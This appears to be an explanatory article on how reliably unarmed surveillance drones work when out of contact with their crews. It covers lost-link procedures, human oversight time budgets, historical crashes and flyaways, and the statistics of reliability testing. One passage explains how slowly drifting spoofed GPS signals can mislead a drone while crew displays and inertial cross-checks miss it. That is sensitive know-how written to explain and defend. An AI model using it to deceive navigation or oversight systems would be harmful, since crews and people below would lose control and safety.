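# Reliability of autonomous intelligence drones operating far from human oversight

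## What an intelligence drone does and how it is tested

An intelligence drone is an uncrewed aircraft used to collect and report information, not to attack. Armed forces, coast guards and border agencies use them to watch coastlines, follow ships and vehicles, and pick up radio and radar signals. The larger types stay in the air for a day or more. People on the ground usually direct the aircraft and interpret its sensor data over a radio or satellite connection, but software is taking over parts of both jobs. On a long flight far from base, the software may have to do both jobs alone for hours, while nobody can see what the drone is doing or correct it. How far users can depend on the drone during that time is first a question of reliability, meaning the probability that a system does what they require, under stated conditions, for a stated time.

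### What the drones collect

The American RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed jet with a wingspan of almost 40 metres, carries most of the usual equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-4 Global Hawk* lists three types of collection. Imagery comes from ordinary cameras, infrared cameras and synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted radio and radar emissions. A moving target indicator is a radar mode that detects moving objects below. The aircraft can collect intelligence for more than 30 hours at a stretch, and in 2014 one flew for 34.3 hours.

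The MQ-4C Triton does similar work over the sea for the US Navy. According to *MQ-4C Triton*, a page from NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft, it flies above 50,000 feet (about 15 kilometres) for more than 24 hours and has a range of 7,400 nautical miles. Shephard Media's *Triton* describes how it identifies a ship. Radar finds vessels at long range, and receivers pick up a ship's electronic emissions and the automatic identification broadcast that gives its name. An optical and infrared camera then provides what the Navy counts as positive identification, and the result goes to a ground station for distribution to commanders. The camera matters because a crew can switch off or falsify the identification broadcast.

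### How operators stay connected

The simplest link is line of sight, a direct radio path between the aircraft and an antenna on the ground. The curve of the Earth limits it. For an aircraft at height *h*, the horizon lies roughly √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius, so a drone 1 kilometre up drops out of sight at about 110 kilometres and one 15 kilometres up at about 440. (Radio waves bend slightly and reach somewhat further.)

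Beyond that distance, a satellite usually relays the signal, but another aircraft can also do it. By 2014 the U.S. Air Force had converted three Global Hawks into flying relay stations, and Naval Technology lists relay equipment in the Triton's payload too. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) describes the usual division of labour for the Reaper, an armed drone that also gathers intelligence. A team at an airfield near the area of operations handles take-off and landing over a line-of-sight link, and a crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. These links carry commands to the aircraft and return sensor data and the aircraft's status. Operators call a failed connection a lost link, and some lost links have ended in accidents.

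### What software can take over

Flying the route is the oldest task delegated to drones. A Global Hawk pilot monitors the aircraft's health and can change its track from a workstation, which is closer to redirecting an autopilot than to flying by hand. Avoiding hazards is harder because the drone must detect other aircraft, including those that broadcast no signal, and turn away in time.

A second person ordinarily directs the sensors and revises the collection plan during the flight. Software can also do this, and it can try to recognise what the sensors show. *Prioritized Real-Time UAV-Based Vessel Detection* (2026) describes one method for ships. A neural network converts a picture of a vessel into a long list of numbers, and the system compares that list with one stored for a reference vessel. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two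 lists when they are treated as arrows in space. A value closer to 1 means a closer match. The comparison is meant to reduce false alarms when several vessels are in view.

The last task, choosing what to report, gets less attention than it should. Satellite capacity is scarce, and a drone that sends everything it records uses a lot of it. Smart Sensor, a Pentagon project to put such software on surveillance drones, will send "pre-processed data rather than raw data", a spokesman told Defense Daily. The CDAO (2022), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, describes the core software as able to control several sensors, draw inferences from what they detect and report its observations without any processing on the ground. This saves satellite capacity and analysts' time, but if the software misses a ship, analysts don't receive the image that would have revealed the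 mistake, at least not during the flight.

An invented patrol drone combines these elements. It is unarmed and flies over the sea for 24 hours at 60 metres per second, or 216 kilometres an hour, covering 5,184 kilometres in a patrol. The Triton is nearly three times as fast. The drone's job is to find ships, classify each one by type, such as fishing boat, tanker or ferry, and report them to a station ashore. For some hours of every patrol it is out of contact, and software flies the route, keeps clear of other aircraft, points the camera, classifies the ships and stores the reports until the link returns.

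### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) provides guidance, not directives, for people who plan and run tests of military systems that act without continuous human control. It distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, which most writing on drones conflates. Autonomy means that someone delegates a task to a machine, which carries it out without outside control. Artificial intelligence is one means of doing the task, and machine learning, in which software learns its rules from data, is one kind of AI.

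Autonomy and AI can each exist with little of the other. The department gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle. Its camera software might use machine learning while its route planner follows rules that programmers wrote, and the vehicle could still count as autonomous if it used no machine learning at all. A program that marks ships on an analyst's screen, by contrast, may be very good AI but have almost no autonomy, because a person does everything that follows.

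In *The End of the Loop*, a law article on human control of military AI, DiNapoli (2026) accepts the distinction, treating autonomy as something that AI enables, but then uses the terms more or less interchangeably. That may be harmless in a legal argument, but not in testing, because the two require different measurements. Testers can score the patrol drone's recognition software on its own by counting how often it classifies ships correctly. To judge the autonomous system, they have to check whether the patrol found and reported the ships it was supposed to find, and excellent recognition software will not help if the camera is pointing at empty water. The Department of Defense compares the AI to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a separate subsystem and then as part of the whole aircraft in flight.

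The distinction also clarifies some official language. The U.S. Navy's *MQ-4C Triton* (2021) describes the aircraft as "autonomously operated" and, a few lines later, lists a crew of five at each ground station: one person for the air vehicle, a tactical coordinator, two for the sensors and one for signals intelligence. These descriptions are consistent if the aircraft does much of the flying itself while the crew still does much of the watching. The question of whether a drone is autonomous therefore has no good answer unless the task is specified.

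### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role in the software's decisions. With a human *in the loop*, the software recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. With a human *on the loop*, the software acts while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. With the human *out of the loop*, the software acts with no oversight.

A human on the loop may supervise only loosely. The Department of Defense gives the example of an operator who monitors a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down. Close supervision requires a person who watches one drone, understands what it is doing and can correct it in time.

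A single flight can pass through all three arrangements. Early in a patrol, for example, the software flies the route while the crew ashore monitors it, so the crew is on the loop. When radar picks up a vessel off the route, the software proposes a detour and waits for an operator to agree, so that operator is in the loop. An hour later the link drops, and the whole crew is out of the loop. The Reaper already makes a version of this last change. The *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper fact sheet*, from the US military's media service, DVIDS, says the crew flies the aircraft by remote control, but if communications fail, it can fly itself to a preprogrammed area until the crew regains control.

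The level of human oversight can differ between tasks at the same moment. The crew might only monitor the route, for example, but approve every ship identification. Changeovers between levels of oversight need separate tests, which have to include the case where the software requires a human to step in and no one does.

DiNapoli thinks the whole "loop" vocabulary is no longer useful, because it suited simple, linear systems and now mostly reassures people that a human is accountable somewhere. This is partly right, since a person "on the loop" has the job of intervening but may not be able to notice a problem soon enough to do so. The phrases can still describe one task at one moment, but they mislead when applied to a whole aircraft.

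### Verification, validation and two kinds of testing

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the user's need in the most realistic conditions testers can arrange. Suppose the patrol drone's specification requires it to detect any vessel longer than 20 metres, at 10 kilometres, in daylight. If trials confirm that it does, the drone passes verification. It still fails validation if the coast guard that ordered it mainly wants to find smugglers in 7-metre boats at night.

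Developmental testing takes place while the design can still change. Specialists look for faults, measure the system against its requirements and send it back for repair. Operational testing takes place closer to when the system enters service, and has typical users try it on the kinds of tasks they will use it for. Verification matters more in developmental testing and validation matters more in operational testing, though the overlap is large.

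Smart Sensor shows the difference. Over four weeks in April and May 2022, an Air Force developmental test squadron flew it at a range in the western United States. This was the first independent test in which government test pilots flew the system on a government-owned aircraft. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who had run the project's original office, contrasted this with putting a capability on a stand-in aircraft and demonstrating it at an exercise, but said it was "not yet an Operational Test environment". The CDAO reported that the team had met most of its technical objectives, but its announcement gave no error rates. A 90-day deployment with the US command for the Indo-Pacific followed in 2023. The manufacturer's announcement, General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024), calls that deployment a successful demonstration at sea, but still describes Smart Sensor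 as a prototype, with another $94.8 million of development and testing to run until March 2026. A successful demonstration shows that the software can do the job, but it is a poor way to find out how often the software fails.

The U.S. Coast Guard finished operational testing of the V-BAT, a surveillance drone, in late July 2025 aboard two of its cutters, *Midgett* and *Stone*. The V-BAT takes off and lands vertically, so it needs little deck space. The Coast Guard's Research and Development Center, rather than the company selling the drone, managed the testing as independent test agent.

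Traditionally, developmental testing came first and operational testing followed, with a decision in between. The Department of Defense now wants the two to merge into a continuum that runs from early research until well after the system enters service, because developers may update an autonomous system's software every week or even every day, and a test result strictly applies only to the version that flew. Operational testing still has its own rules, which the Department of Defense (2024) set out for AI-enabled and autonomous systems in a manual that took effect that December.

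Suppose the patrol drone classifies every ship correctly on 100 test patrols. That is good evidence that it works, though judging how good requires statistics. If all 100 patrols took place in summer, they provide little evidence of how well the camera works in spray and low cloud in January. The software may also have been right for a bad reason. If every fishing boat in the test area stayed close to shore, a program that labelled ships by their distance from land would have scored just as well, but it would go wrong as soon as the fleet moved out to sea. Anyone deciding whether to leave the drone unsupervised for several hours therefore needs to know whether it works, under what conditions it has been shown to work, and whether it makes decisions for sound reasons.

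## What distance does to human oversight

On 4 September 2017, a crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada took over a Predator, an armed drone that also gathers intelligence, from the previous crew. The aircraft was about 16 hours into a mission in US Central Command's area, which includes the Middle East and parts of North Africa and Asia. About a minute after the handover, the satellite link failed, and the drone crashed. The accident report did not establish why the link failed, according to Air Force Times' *Predator drone crashed after signal loss, report says* (2019). Another Predator from the same base had crashed two weeks earlier, after its crew permanently lost contact about 90 minutes into a mission, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Predator Accident Investigation Released*.

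Both crews had been supervising an aircraft on another continent until the link failed, so distance alone hadn't prevented oversight. Distance does make oversight more fragile, because a drone beyond the horizon depends on a relay. But oversight can also fail at close range. An operator can't correct a drone five kilometres away if someone is jamming the link by transmitting noise on the same frequency so that the receiver can't pick out the signal.

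### Four conditions

A person can oversee a drone only while the link works, the data it carries show the problem, someone is monitoring those data, and corrections reach the drone in time.

The link can fail in only one direction. If the drone can send but not receive, the crew may see a mistake but be unable to stop it. Even with a perfect link, the data can be inadequate. Suppose the patrol drone reports only its position and the type of each ship it finds. If the software labels a tanker as a ferry, the crew sees the word "ferry" and has no reason to object. Supervisors can also get tired, lose focus and make mistakes.

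Small gaps in each condition add up. If each of the four held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold at once about 96 per cent of the time (0.99⁴). A 24-hour patrol would then lack effective oversight for a total of about 57 minutes. Real gaps are less evenly spread, because one jammer or broken antenna can cut the link for hours.

### The time budget

A correction is in time if

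*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(manoeuvre) < *t*(harm),

where the last term is the time until the harm occurs. Suppose the patrol drone, flying at 60 metres per second, has turned by mistake towards a border 20 kilometres away. It will cross in 20,000/60, or about 333 seconds.

The drone needs part of that time to turn. An aircraft's turning radius is *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*), where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *θ* is the angle of bank. At 20 degrees of bank, the patrol drone's radius is about 1 kilometre, so it has to start turning about 17 seconds before it would reach the border, which leaves 316 seconds.

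The satellite link uses very little of this time. Many communications satellites sit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and a radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up and back down. The drone's position report and the crew's command each make that trip, so together they take about half a second. Even if the equipment increases the delay to 2 seconds, the crew still has 314 seconds to notice and decide.

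Noticing an error can use up far more of the available time. Even with a perfect link, an operator who looks after several drones and checks this one every five minutes might not see the wrong turn for 300 seconds, which leaves 14 seconds to work out what has happened and choose a response.

A four-minute outage would also be barely tolerable, leaving the crew 74 seconds to react. In a two-hour outage the drone could fly 432 kilometres, more than 21 times the distance to the border. The simplest remedy is to patrol further from the hazard. At 100 kilometres from the border, the crew would have nearly 28 minutes before the drone crossed it, even with the same radio, though the camera might no longer reach what they wanted to see.

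Other hazards allow much less time. If an aircraft approaches head-on at a combined speed of 200 metres per second and the drone first detects it at 4 kilometres, they meet in 20 seconds. A 2-second delay uses a tenth of that time before an operator can start to assess the problem, which is a good reason to let the drone avoid traffic by itself. Spacecraft designers face longer delays, and *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the reasons for making spacecraft more autonomous.

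### What the drone does when the link drops

If a crew may lose contact with a drone, somebody has to decide beforehand what it will do without them. The Department of Defense notes that removing human control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. That responsibility includes the lost-link procedure, a set of responses the drone carries out when it stops receiving its operators' signals. A typical procedure combines several of the responses below, roughly in this order.

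| Response | Purpose | When it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Avoids abandoning a task over a brief dropout | Near a border: in 30 seconds the patrol drone flies another 1.8 km |
| Climb | Extends the horizon, so a direct radio link may return | Ice or other aircraft lie above, or the climb gives a jammer on the ground a clearer path to the drone |
| Loiter (circle at a set point) | Keeps the drone where the crew expects it while they repair the link | It burns fuel needed for the flight home, or keeps the drone over a hostile coast |
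| Return | Brings the drone back within reach of a local antenna | A storm or closed airspace lies on the way, or the drone took off from a ship that has since moved |
| Continue | Completes a mission that planners expected to fly in silence | The navigation is faulty, or the plan is out of date and nobody can cancel it |
| Land elsewhere | Saves the aircraft when it can't reach its base | The drone's position is inaccurate, or something is blocking the runway |
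| Ditch or self-destruct | Keeps the aircraft away from people, or its equipment away from an adversary | People or boats are below, or the link would have come back |

The right choice can change during a flight, so the software has to keep recalculating. Suppose the patrol drone loses contact 1,500 kilometres from base with fuel for 10 hours. In still air the flight home takes 6.9 hours, so the drone could circle for about 3 hours first, ignoring any reserve. A headwind of 15 metres per second stretches the flight home to 9.3 hours and leaves about 44 minutes for circling. A drone instructed to loiter for two hours and then return would get home in still air, but in that headwind it would run out of fuel and crash into the sea.

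To carry out its lost-link procedure, a drone has to detect that the command link has gone and determine its own position. A jammer may block the command link and satellite navigation together, so that the procedure starts just as the drone's position becomes least certain.

### Jamming and false navigation signals

A drone usually finds its position by timing signals from navigation satellites, such as GPS. The signals are easy to drown out because they come from far away. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the same transmitted power arrives about four million times as strong from a jammer 10 kilometres away as from a GPS satellite 20,200 kilometres up.

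A drone with a jammed receiver can at least detect that it has lost its position and switch to inertial navigation. This tracks the drone's movement from its last known position by adding up measured accelerations and rotations, so small errors add up too. Planners of the D-21, an American reconnaissance drone of the 1960s, expected an error of up to 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 kilometres) per hour, according to *TAGBOARD Program Concept* (1968), a paper from the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency. At that rate, a drone could be up to 5.6 kilometres off after two hours, which is accurate enough to stay clear of a border 20 kilometres away but far too inaccurate for landing on a runway. Small drones carry cheaper sensors that drift much faster.

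Spoofing, the transmission of false navigation signals, is hard for a remote crew to notice. A transmitter imitates the satellites' signals, and the drone's receiver calculates a plausible but wrong position. If the false position drifts slowly east, the autopilot steers west to compensate. The crew's map plots the position the drone reports, so it shows the aircraft on its route while the aircraft is actually flying west of it. A crew watching carefully over a working link can still miss the error.

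Software can compare the satellite position with the inertial one, which will reveal a sudden jump but may not reveal a slow shift. If the inertial system can drift by 2.8 kilometres an hour, a false shift of 2 kilometres an hour looks like ordinary error, although it would take 10 hours to carry the drone across a 20-kilometre margin. Matching camera images to a map of the coast would help, except over the open sea.

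Outsiders can rarely tell afterwards what kind of interference took place, if any. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011. One claim is that false GPS signals led it to an Iranian runway, but how Iran brought it down is still unclear. In March 2026, a drone of Ukrainian origin crashed in Latvia after flying in from Russia. The Latvian National Armed Forces' *Work at the site of the crashed drone in Latvia* (2026) attributes the crash to the war and notes that Russian electronic warfare can change the paths of Ukrainian drones. It does not specify a method or establish that interference diverted this drone.

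### A drone that was meant to be silent

The D-21, code-named Tagboard, was designed to fly unsupervised for most of its mission. A B-52 bomber launched it, and it then flew at more than three times the speed of sound to photograph China on film. For about the first ten minutes, officers in the bomber received telemetry on the drone's position, speed and condition, and could destroy it by radio. The drone was then meant to switch off its transmitter and command receiver. The National Reconnaissance Office wanted the receiver off so that no accidental or hostile command could disturb the flight. Near the end, the drone was to eject its camera and film by parachute for an aircraft to catch, and then destroy itself with an explosive charge. If a mission failed earlier, descending through a set altitude would trigger the same charge.

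The first mission over China, on 10 November 1969, failed because of a rounding problem. The drone's navigation computer held a list of destination points, each with an action such as a turn or a switch. At points with little or no turn, it marked the point as reached once it calculated that the drone was within 10 miles. It took the points in order, so one missed point blocked all the later ones. Its approximations of sines and cosines produced an error of 11.6 miles at the third point, so the calculated distance may never have fallen to 10 miles, even when the drone was directly overhead.

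The drone's radio equipment was to go silent at the third point. The National Reconnaissance Office's *TAGBOARD Flight* (1970) reports that the last telemetry placed the drone 9 miles beyond that point, with no confirmation that the computer had registered passing it. At Mach 3.27, the drone covers 9 miles in roughly 15 seconds. A backup command from the B-52 then switched off the transmitter and receiver, which removed any chance of seeing or correcting the fault. The drone probably flew straight on into the Soviet Union until its fuel ran out.

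So the planners had given up the link on purpose, but the data and the time budget were inadequate even before that. The only sign of trouble was a missing confirmation, which the officers had seconds to interpret. Blaming them would be harsh, since analysts on the ground first concluded that the drone had flown its route and that a radio beacon had failed near the recovery area. The office believed that the drone had destroyed itself on the way down, as the fallback intended, and that debris had landed about 75 miles east of the Aral Sea, but nobody had observed this.

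Earlier tests over the Pacific had not revealed the fault because the size of the error depended on latitude and longitude. The pre-mission check also missed it, because planners ran it on a larger, more accurate computer than the drone's. The fix was to raise the limit from 10 miles to 17, above the worst possible error of 13.3 miles in the Northern Hemisphere, and to run each future flight plan through the drone's own computer. The National Reconnaissance Office's *TAGBOARD Missions* (1970) describes an added "fail safe" feature to control the flight path and a February 1970 test in which the drone flew 2,969 miles in 93 minutes.

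The repair seems to have worked. On the second mission, in December 1970, the drone flew its programmed route, but the parachute system malfunctioned and the film was lost at sea, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Summary of TAGBOARD B-52 Launches*. The third drone also flew as programmed, in March 1971, but its film was lost too. The office's *TAGBOARD Mission Over South China* (1971) attributes that loss to a damaged parachute system and to errors by a Navy ship's crew, who let the package sink. UAS Vision's *The Blackbird Had a Drone Sidekick* reports that the fourth drone never reached the meeting point. The drones therefore navigated successfully without supervision on at least two of the four flights, but no film was recovered. The Air Force cancelled the programme in 1971.

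### Fallbacks that did not run

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed surveillance helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The lost-link procedure should have brought the helicopter back to base, but it flew north-west. It travelled 23 miles (37 kilometres) and entered restricted airspace near Washington, according to the Navy account quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that a spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the city.

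The helicopter's link failed, and so did the automatic fallback, which the Navy traced to a software anomaly. The Register reports that a user's action also contributed. The operators knew they had a problem and restored the link in time to regain control by switching to another ground control station. That recovery depended on having a second station within range, which a drone far out over an ocean may not have.

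On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched an RQ-7 Shadow, a small surveillance drone, on a training flight and lost the link almost at once. Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reports that radar showed the drone flying east into New Mexico, turning sharply north and continuing towards Colorado, at 12,000 feet or higher by the end. The Civil Air Patrol tracked it on radar for 5 hours and 10 minutes before losing it in the mountains.

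The Army searched near the launch site, found nothing and concluded that the drone had probably disintegrated there. On 9 February a hiker found it in a tree outside Denver, about 630 miles (1,000 kilometres) from the launch site. Radar had recorded the flight, but the data evidently did not reach the searchers in time to direct them. The Shadow's advertised range of 77 miles (124 kilometres) may also have misled them, because it is the reach of the ground station's radio, not the distance the aircraft can fly. The aircraft can stay up for about nine hours, and at the roughly 125 kilometres an hour that the radar track implies, it could travel more than 1,100 kilometres.

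The Shadow's software can return it to its launch point after a lost link, but that did not happen here. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for uncrewed systems, thought it reasonable to assume that the drone had kept flying on its last heading. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the radar track shows a 90-degree turn. The Army had not released a cause when Scharre commented.

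### The Tu-141 in Zagreb

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Soviet-built Tu-141 reconnaissance drone flew over Romania and Hungary and crashed near student residences in Zagreb, Croatia. It damaged dozens of parked vehicles but hurt nobody. The Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Minister Banožić and Admiral Hranj on the crash* (2022) gives its speed as 700 kilometres an hour and its altitude as 1,300 metres. It entered Croatia at 22:57 and crashed at 23:04. AFP's *Drone that crashed in Zagreb carried a bomb* (2022) gives the distance from the Ukrainian border to Zagreb as about 550 kilometres, so at that speed the drone spent about three-quarters of an hour over three NATO countries.

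The drone may not have been on an intelligence mission. Within days, Croatia's defence minister reported traces of explosive and parts of an aerial bomb in the wreckage. Some military analysts disagreed that it had carried a bomb. Ivan Selak, a retired air force pilot, argued in N1's *Military experts disagree with claims that drone carried a 120 kg bomb* that a real bomb would have destroyed half of the nearby dormitory. Others suspected a charge for destroying the drone's own equipment and data. NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that the drone was unarmed, according to RFE/RL.

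In April investigators identified fragments of a Soviet-made OFAB 100-120 bomb. They found no trace of a military explosive such as TNT, and Euronews (2022) reports that the bomb was filled with an unconventional organic powder that the blast destroyed. The fragments are better evidence of what the drone carried than an estimate of how big the explosion should have been. Somebody had probably turned a reconnaissance drone into an improvised weapon.

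It is still not settled who launched the drone. The Croatian government's *This kind of incident cannot happen again, closer cooperation is needed* says it came from Ukrainian territory, but both Ukraine and Russia denied that it was theirs. In November 2024 Croatia's prime minister said that Ukraine had never answered his government's questions, according to N1's *Prime Minister says Croatia never received a response from Ukraine* (2024). Without knowing who launched the drone, outsiders can't tell whether it ever had a working link or a crew monitoring it. NATO's air defences tracked the flight, but tracking a drone doesn't make it possible to steer it, and Croatian officials complained that nobody had warned them, as Bandic (2022) reported in *Investigators* for the Associated Press.

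The drone began an automatic landing near the city, but the landing failed. Investigators blamed a malfunction of the landing system's parachute. The government had earlier said that the drone ran out of fuel. Both explanations could be true if low fuel triggered the landing, though that is a guess. In either case, the drone was coming down in a densely populated area, where a working parachute would have reduced the danger but not removed it.

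### Losses since 2025

The US Navy lost an MQ-4C Triton, a large maritime drone, on 9 April 2026. It had patrolled the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz for about three hours and was apparently returning to its base in Italy. Flight-tracking data in TWZ's *Navy MQ-4C Triton's fate unknown after disappearing from flight tracking* (2026) show it crossing into Saudi airspace and then turning suddenly north-east, towards Iran. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026) reports that it descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes before the signal ended. Five days later the Naval Safety Command confirmed the crash in its public list of mishaps, according to EurAsian Times' *U.S. Navy confirms loss of $240 million MQ-4C Triton drone* (2026).

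The drone's transponder, the radio that identifies it to air traffic controllers, reportedly sent code 7400, which means a lost link, and then 7700, a general emergency. TWZ's *Navy MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone crash in the Middle East finally confirmed* (2026) attributes the first code to reports rather than to the Navy. A lost link is therefore likely but not certain, and it could have resulted from another failure, such as a loss of electrical power. The turn towards Iran doesn't look like a return to Italy, and any fallback the software attempted did not prevent the crash.

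When a drone's own fallback fails, someone else may have to bring it down. In December 2025 Turkish F-16s intercepted a drone approaching from the Black Sea that Turkey's defence ministry described as out of control, and shot it down away from populated areas, according to Associated Press' *Turkish fighter planes shoot down 'out of control' drone* (2025). Days later an apparent Orlan-10, a Russian-made reconnaissance drone, was found near the Turkish city of Izmit, about 30 kilometres inland. The interior ministry gave no cause, according to The New Arab's *Turkey says crashed drone believed to be Russian-made* (2025). The US Air Force had to bring down one of its own Reapers over Afghanistan in September 2009. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) compares that incident to the Fire Scout's. To intercept a drone, someone has to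 detect it, decide that it is dangerous and get a fighter to it. The patrol drone's 333 seconds would seldom be enough unless the fighter were already in the air.

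## Reliability and how much testing it takes to show it

A coast guard can't use the accidents above to estimate how often to expect another, because the number of flights that went well is not given. A reliability figure is a probability, and it means little unless testers specify the task, the conditions and the length of time. For the patrol drone, the task might be to follow the planned route and return, in winds up to 15 metres per second, over 24 hours. Testers also have to agree in advance what counts as a failure. If they decide only after the flight whether to count an event such as the camera freezing for ten minutes and recovering, they can get almost any result they want.

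People often confuse reliability with other properties, and a drone can have one without the other.

| Property | Meaning | How it can part from reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The share of time the drone is fit for use | The drone completes every 24-hour patrol but then spends 72 hours in maintenance, so it is available a quarter of the time |
| Robustness | How well the drone copes outside its stated conditions | Two drones do equally well in winds up to 15 metres per second; at 20, one limps home and the other crashes |
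| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable harm | The engine fails and the drone glides into empty sea, so the patrol has failed but nobody was in danger |
| Security | Resistance to deliberate interference | The drone flies 3,000 hours without a fault, then follows the first false navigation signal anyone sends it |
| Accuracy | How closely reports match the truth | The classifier runs all night without stopping and labels one tanker in five as a ferry |

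Accuracy is part of reliability if the requirement includes it, for example that the drone must classify at least 95 per cent of ships correctly on every patrol. In the US Air Force handbook *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, Livermore and Leonard (2020) distinguish accuracy from reliability and treat trust as depending mainly on a demonstrated combination of both.

### Flying, finishing and reporting

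A reliable drone can mean one that stays in the air, one that completes its missions, or one that reports correctly. The D-21 completed none of its four missions, although its navigation worked on at least two. A drone with a poor engine might crash on every tenth patrol but send back only correct reports. A drone that returns on time from every patrol but mislabels ships is a harder problem for unsupervised flight, because its missions appear successful.

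The right measure of reliability depends on what the system has to do, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A rate of failures per hour suits continuous control, such as keeping the aircraft level. A probability of failure on demand suits a function that acts only when something happens, such as turning away from another aircraft. For a mission with a natural length, such as a patrol, the obvious measure is the probability of finishing it without a failure.

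Evidence for the three claims also builds up at different speeds. If the patrol drone meets 40 ships a day, 100 patrols give testers 100 missions, 2,400 flight hours and 4,000 classified ships, so they learn about the classifier much sooner than about the engine. Repeat sightings of the same ship add less evidence than sightings of new ones. Because errors add up over a patrol, a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all 40 ships right on only 67 per cent of patrols.

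### From a failure rate to a patrol

Software doesn't wear out, so it may seem odd to give it a failure rate at all. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why engineers do it anyway. A program contains the same faults from its first day to its last, but the outside world feeds it inputs in an unpredictable order, and it fails when an input happens to hit a fault. Suppose each input has the same small probability *p* of causing a failure, and the program handles *K* inputs an hour. The probability of getting through *t* hours is then (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which for small *p* is very nearly exp(−*Kpt*). Writing *M* for 1/(*Kp*) gives the usual formula:

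*R*(*t*) = exp(−*t*/*M*)

*M* is the mean time between critical failures, which are failures that end the patrol or make it useless. Software that handles ten inputs a second processes 36,000 an hour, so an *M* of 1,000 hours means an average of one critical failure per 36 million inputs.

With that *M*, a 24-hour patrol succeeds with probability exp(−0.024), or 97.6 per cent. Over 100 patrols, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−2.4), or about 91 per cent. A drone with an *M* of 1,000 hours has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, though the mean is easy to misread as a guarantee.

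The formula assumes a constant failure rate, with the 23rd hour of a patrol no more dangerous than the second. This may not hold for drones. Littlewood and Strigini note that dangerous failures of flight-control electronics are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight makes more sense for them than a rate per hour. Ice can build up over a long flight, and inertial navigation drifts further the longer the satellite signal is missing. If the rate varies, testers can learn little about a 24-hour patrol from 24 one-hour flights. Butler and Finelli add that testers would then have to estimate the rate separately for each stage of the mission, which takes even more testing.

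### Counting clean hours

Testers who have seen no failures can still put a ceiling on the failure rate. If the true rate is *λ* per hour, the probability of *T* hours without a failure is exp(−*λT*). That falls to 5 per cent when *λT* = ln 20, which is 2.996, so

*λ* ≈ 3/*T*.

A drone with a failure rate above 3/*T* has less than a one in 20 chance of completing a test of length *T* without a failure. If a drone does complete one, testers therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*T*. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is that low, because that probability also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the test.

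To show a rate below one failure per 1,000 hours, the patrol drone needs about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 125 patrols. The 100 faultless test patrols imagined earlier total 2,400 hours, enough to show a rate below one failure per 800 hours. Smart Sensor's 90-day deployment in 2023 would have shown a rate below one per 720 hours if the software had run day and night without a fault, but no one has claimed that it did. Showing a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 625 days for a fleet of 20 drones flying continuously.

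Good drones can also fail such a test. A drone that averages 3,000 hours between failures, three times the claimed figure, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 hours without one. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need to average about 28,500 hours.

One failure during testing doesn't rule out the reliability claim, but it increases the amount of testing needed to support it by more than half. The numbers below come from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures when the failure rate is constant.

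| Failures seen | Hours to show fewer than 1 per 1,000 hours | Hours to show fewer than 1 per 100,000 hours | Days for 20 drones flying continuously, at the stricter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 625 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 474,000 | 988 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 | 1,312 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 775,000 | 1,615 |

These figures hold only if the testers fixed the length of the test beforehand. Suppose they accept the drone after 3,000 hours without a failure or, if it fails once in that time, after 4,740 hours in total without a second failure. A drone that fails on average once per 1,000 hours then has two chances to pass, and its probability of acceptance rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

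The calculation also assumes that no failures occurred, but testers can only record the failures they notice. If they catch only half, they need 6,000 hours without an observed failure instead of 3,000. This matters little for crashes but a lot for reports from the hours out of contact, when nobody else may have seen the ship.

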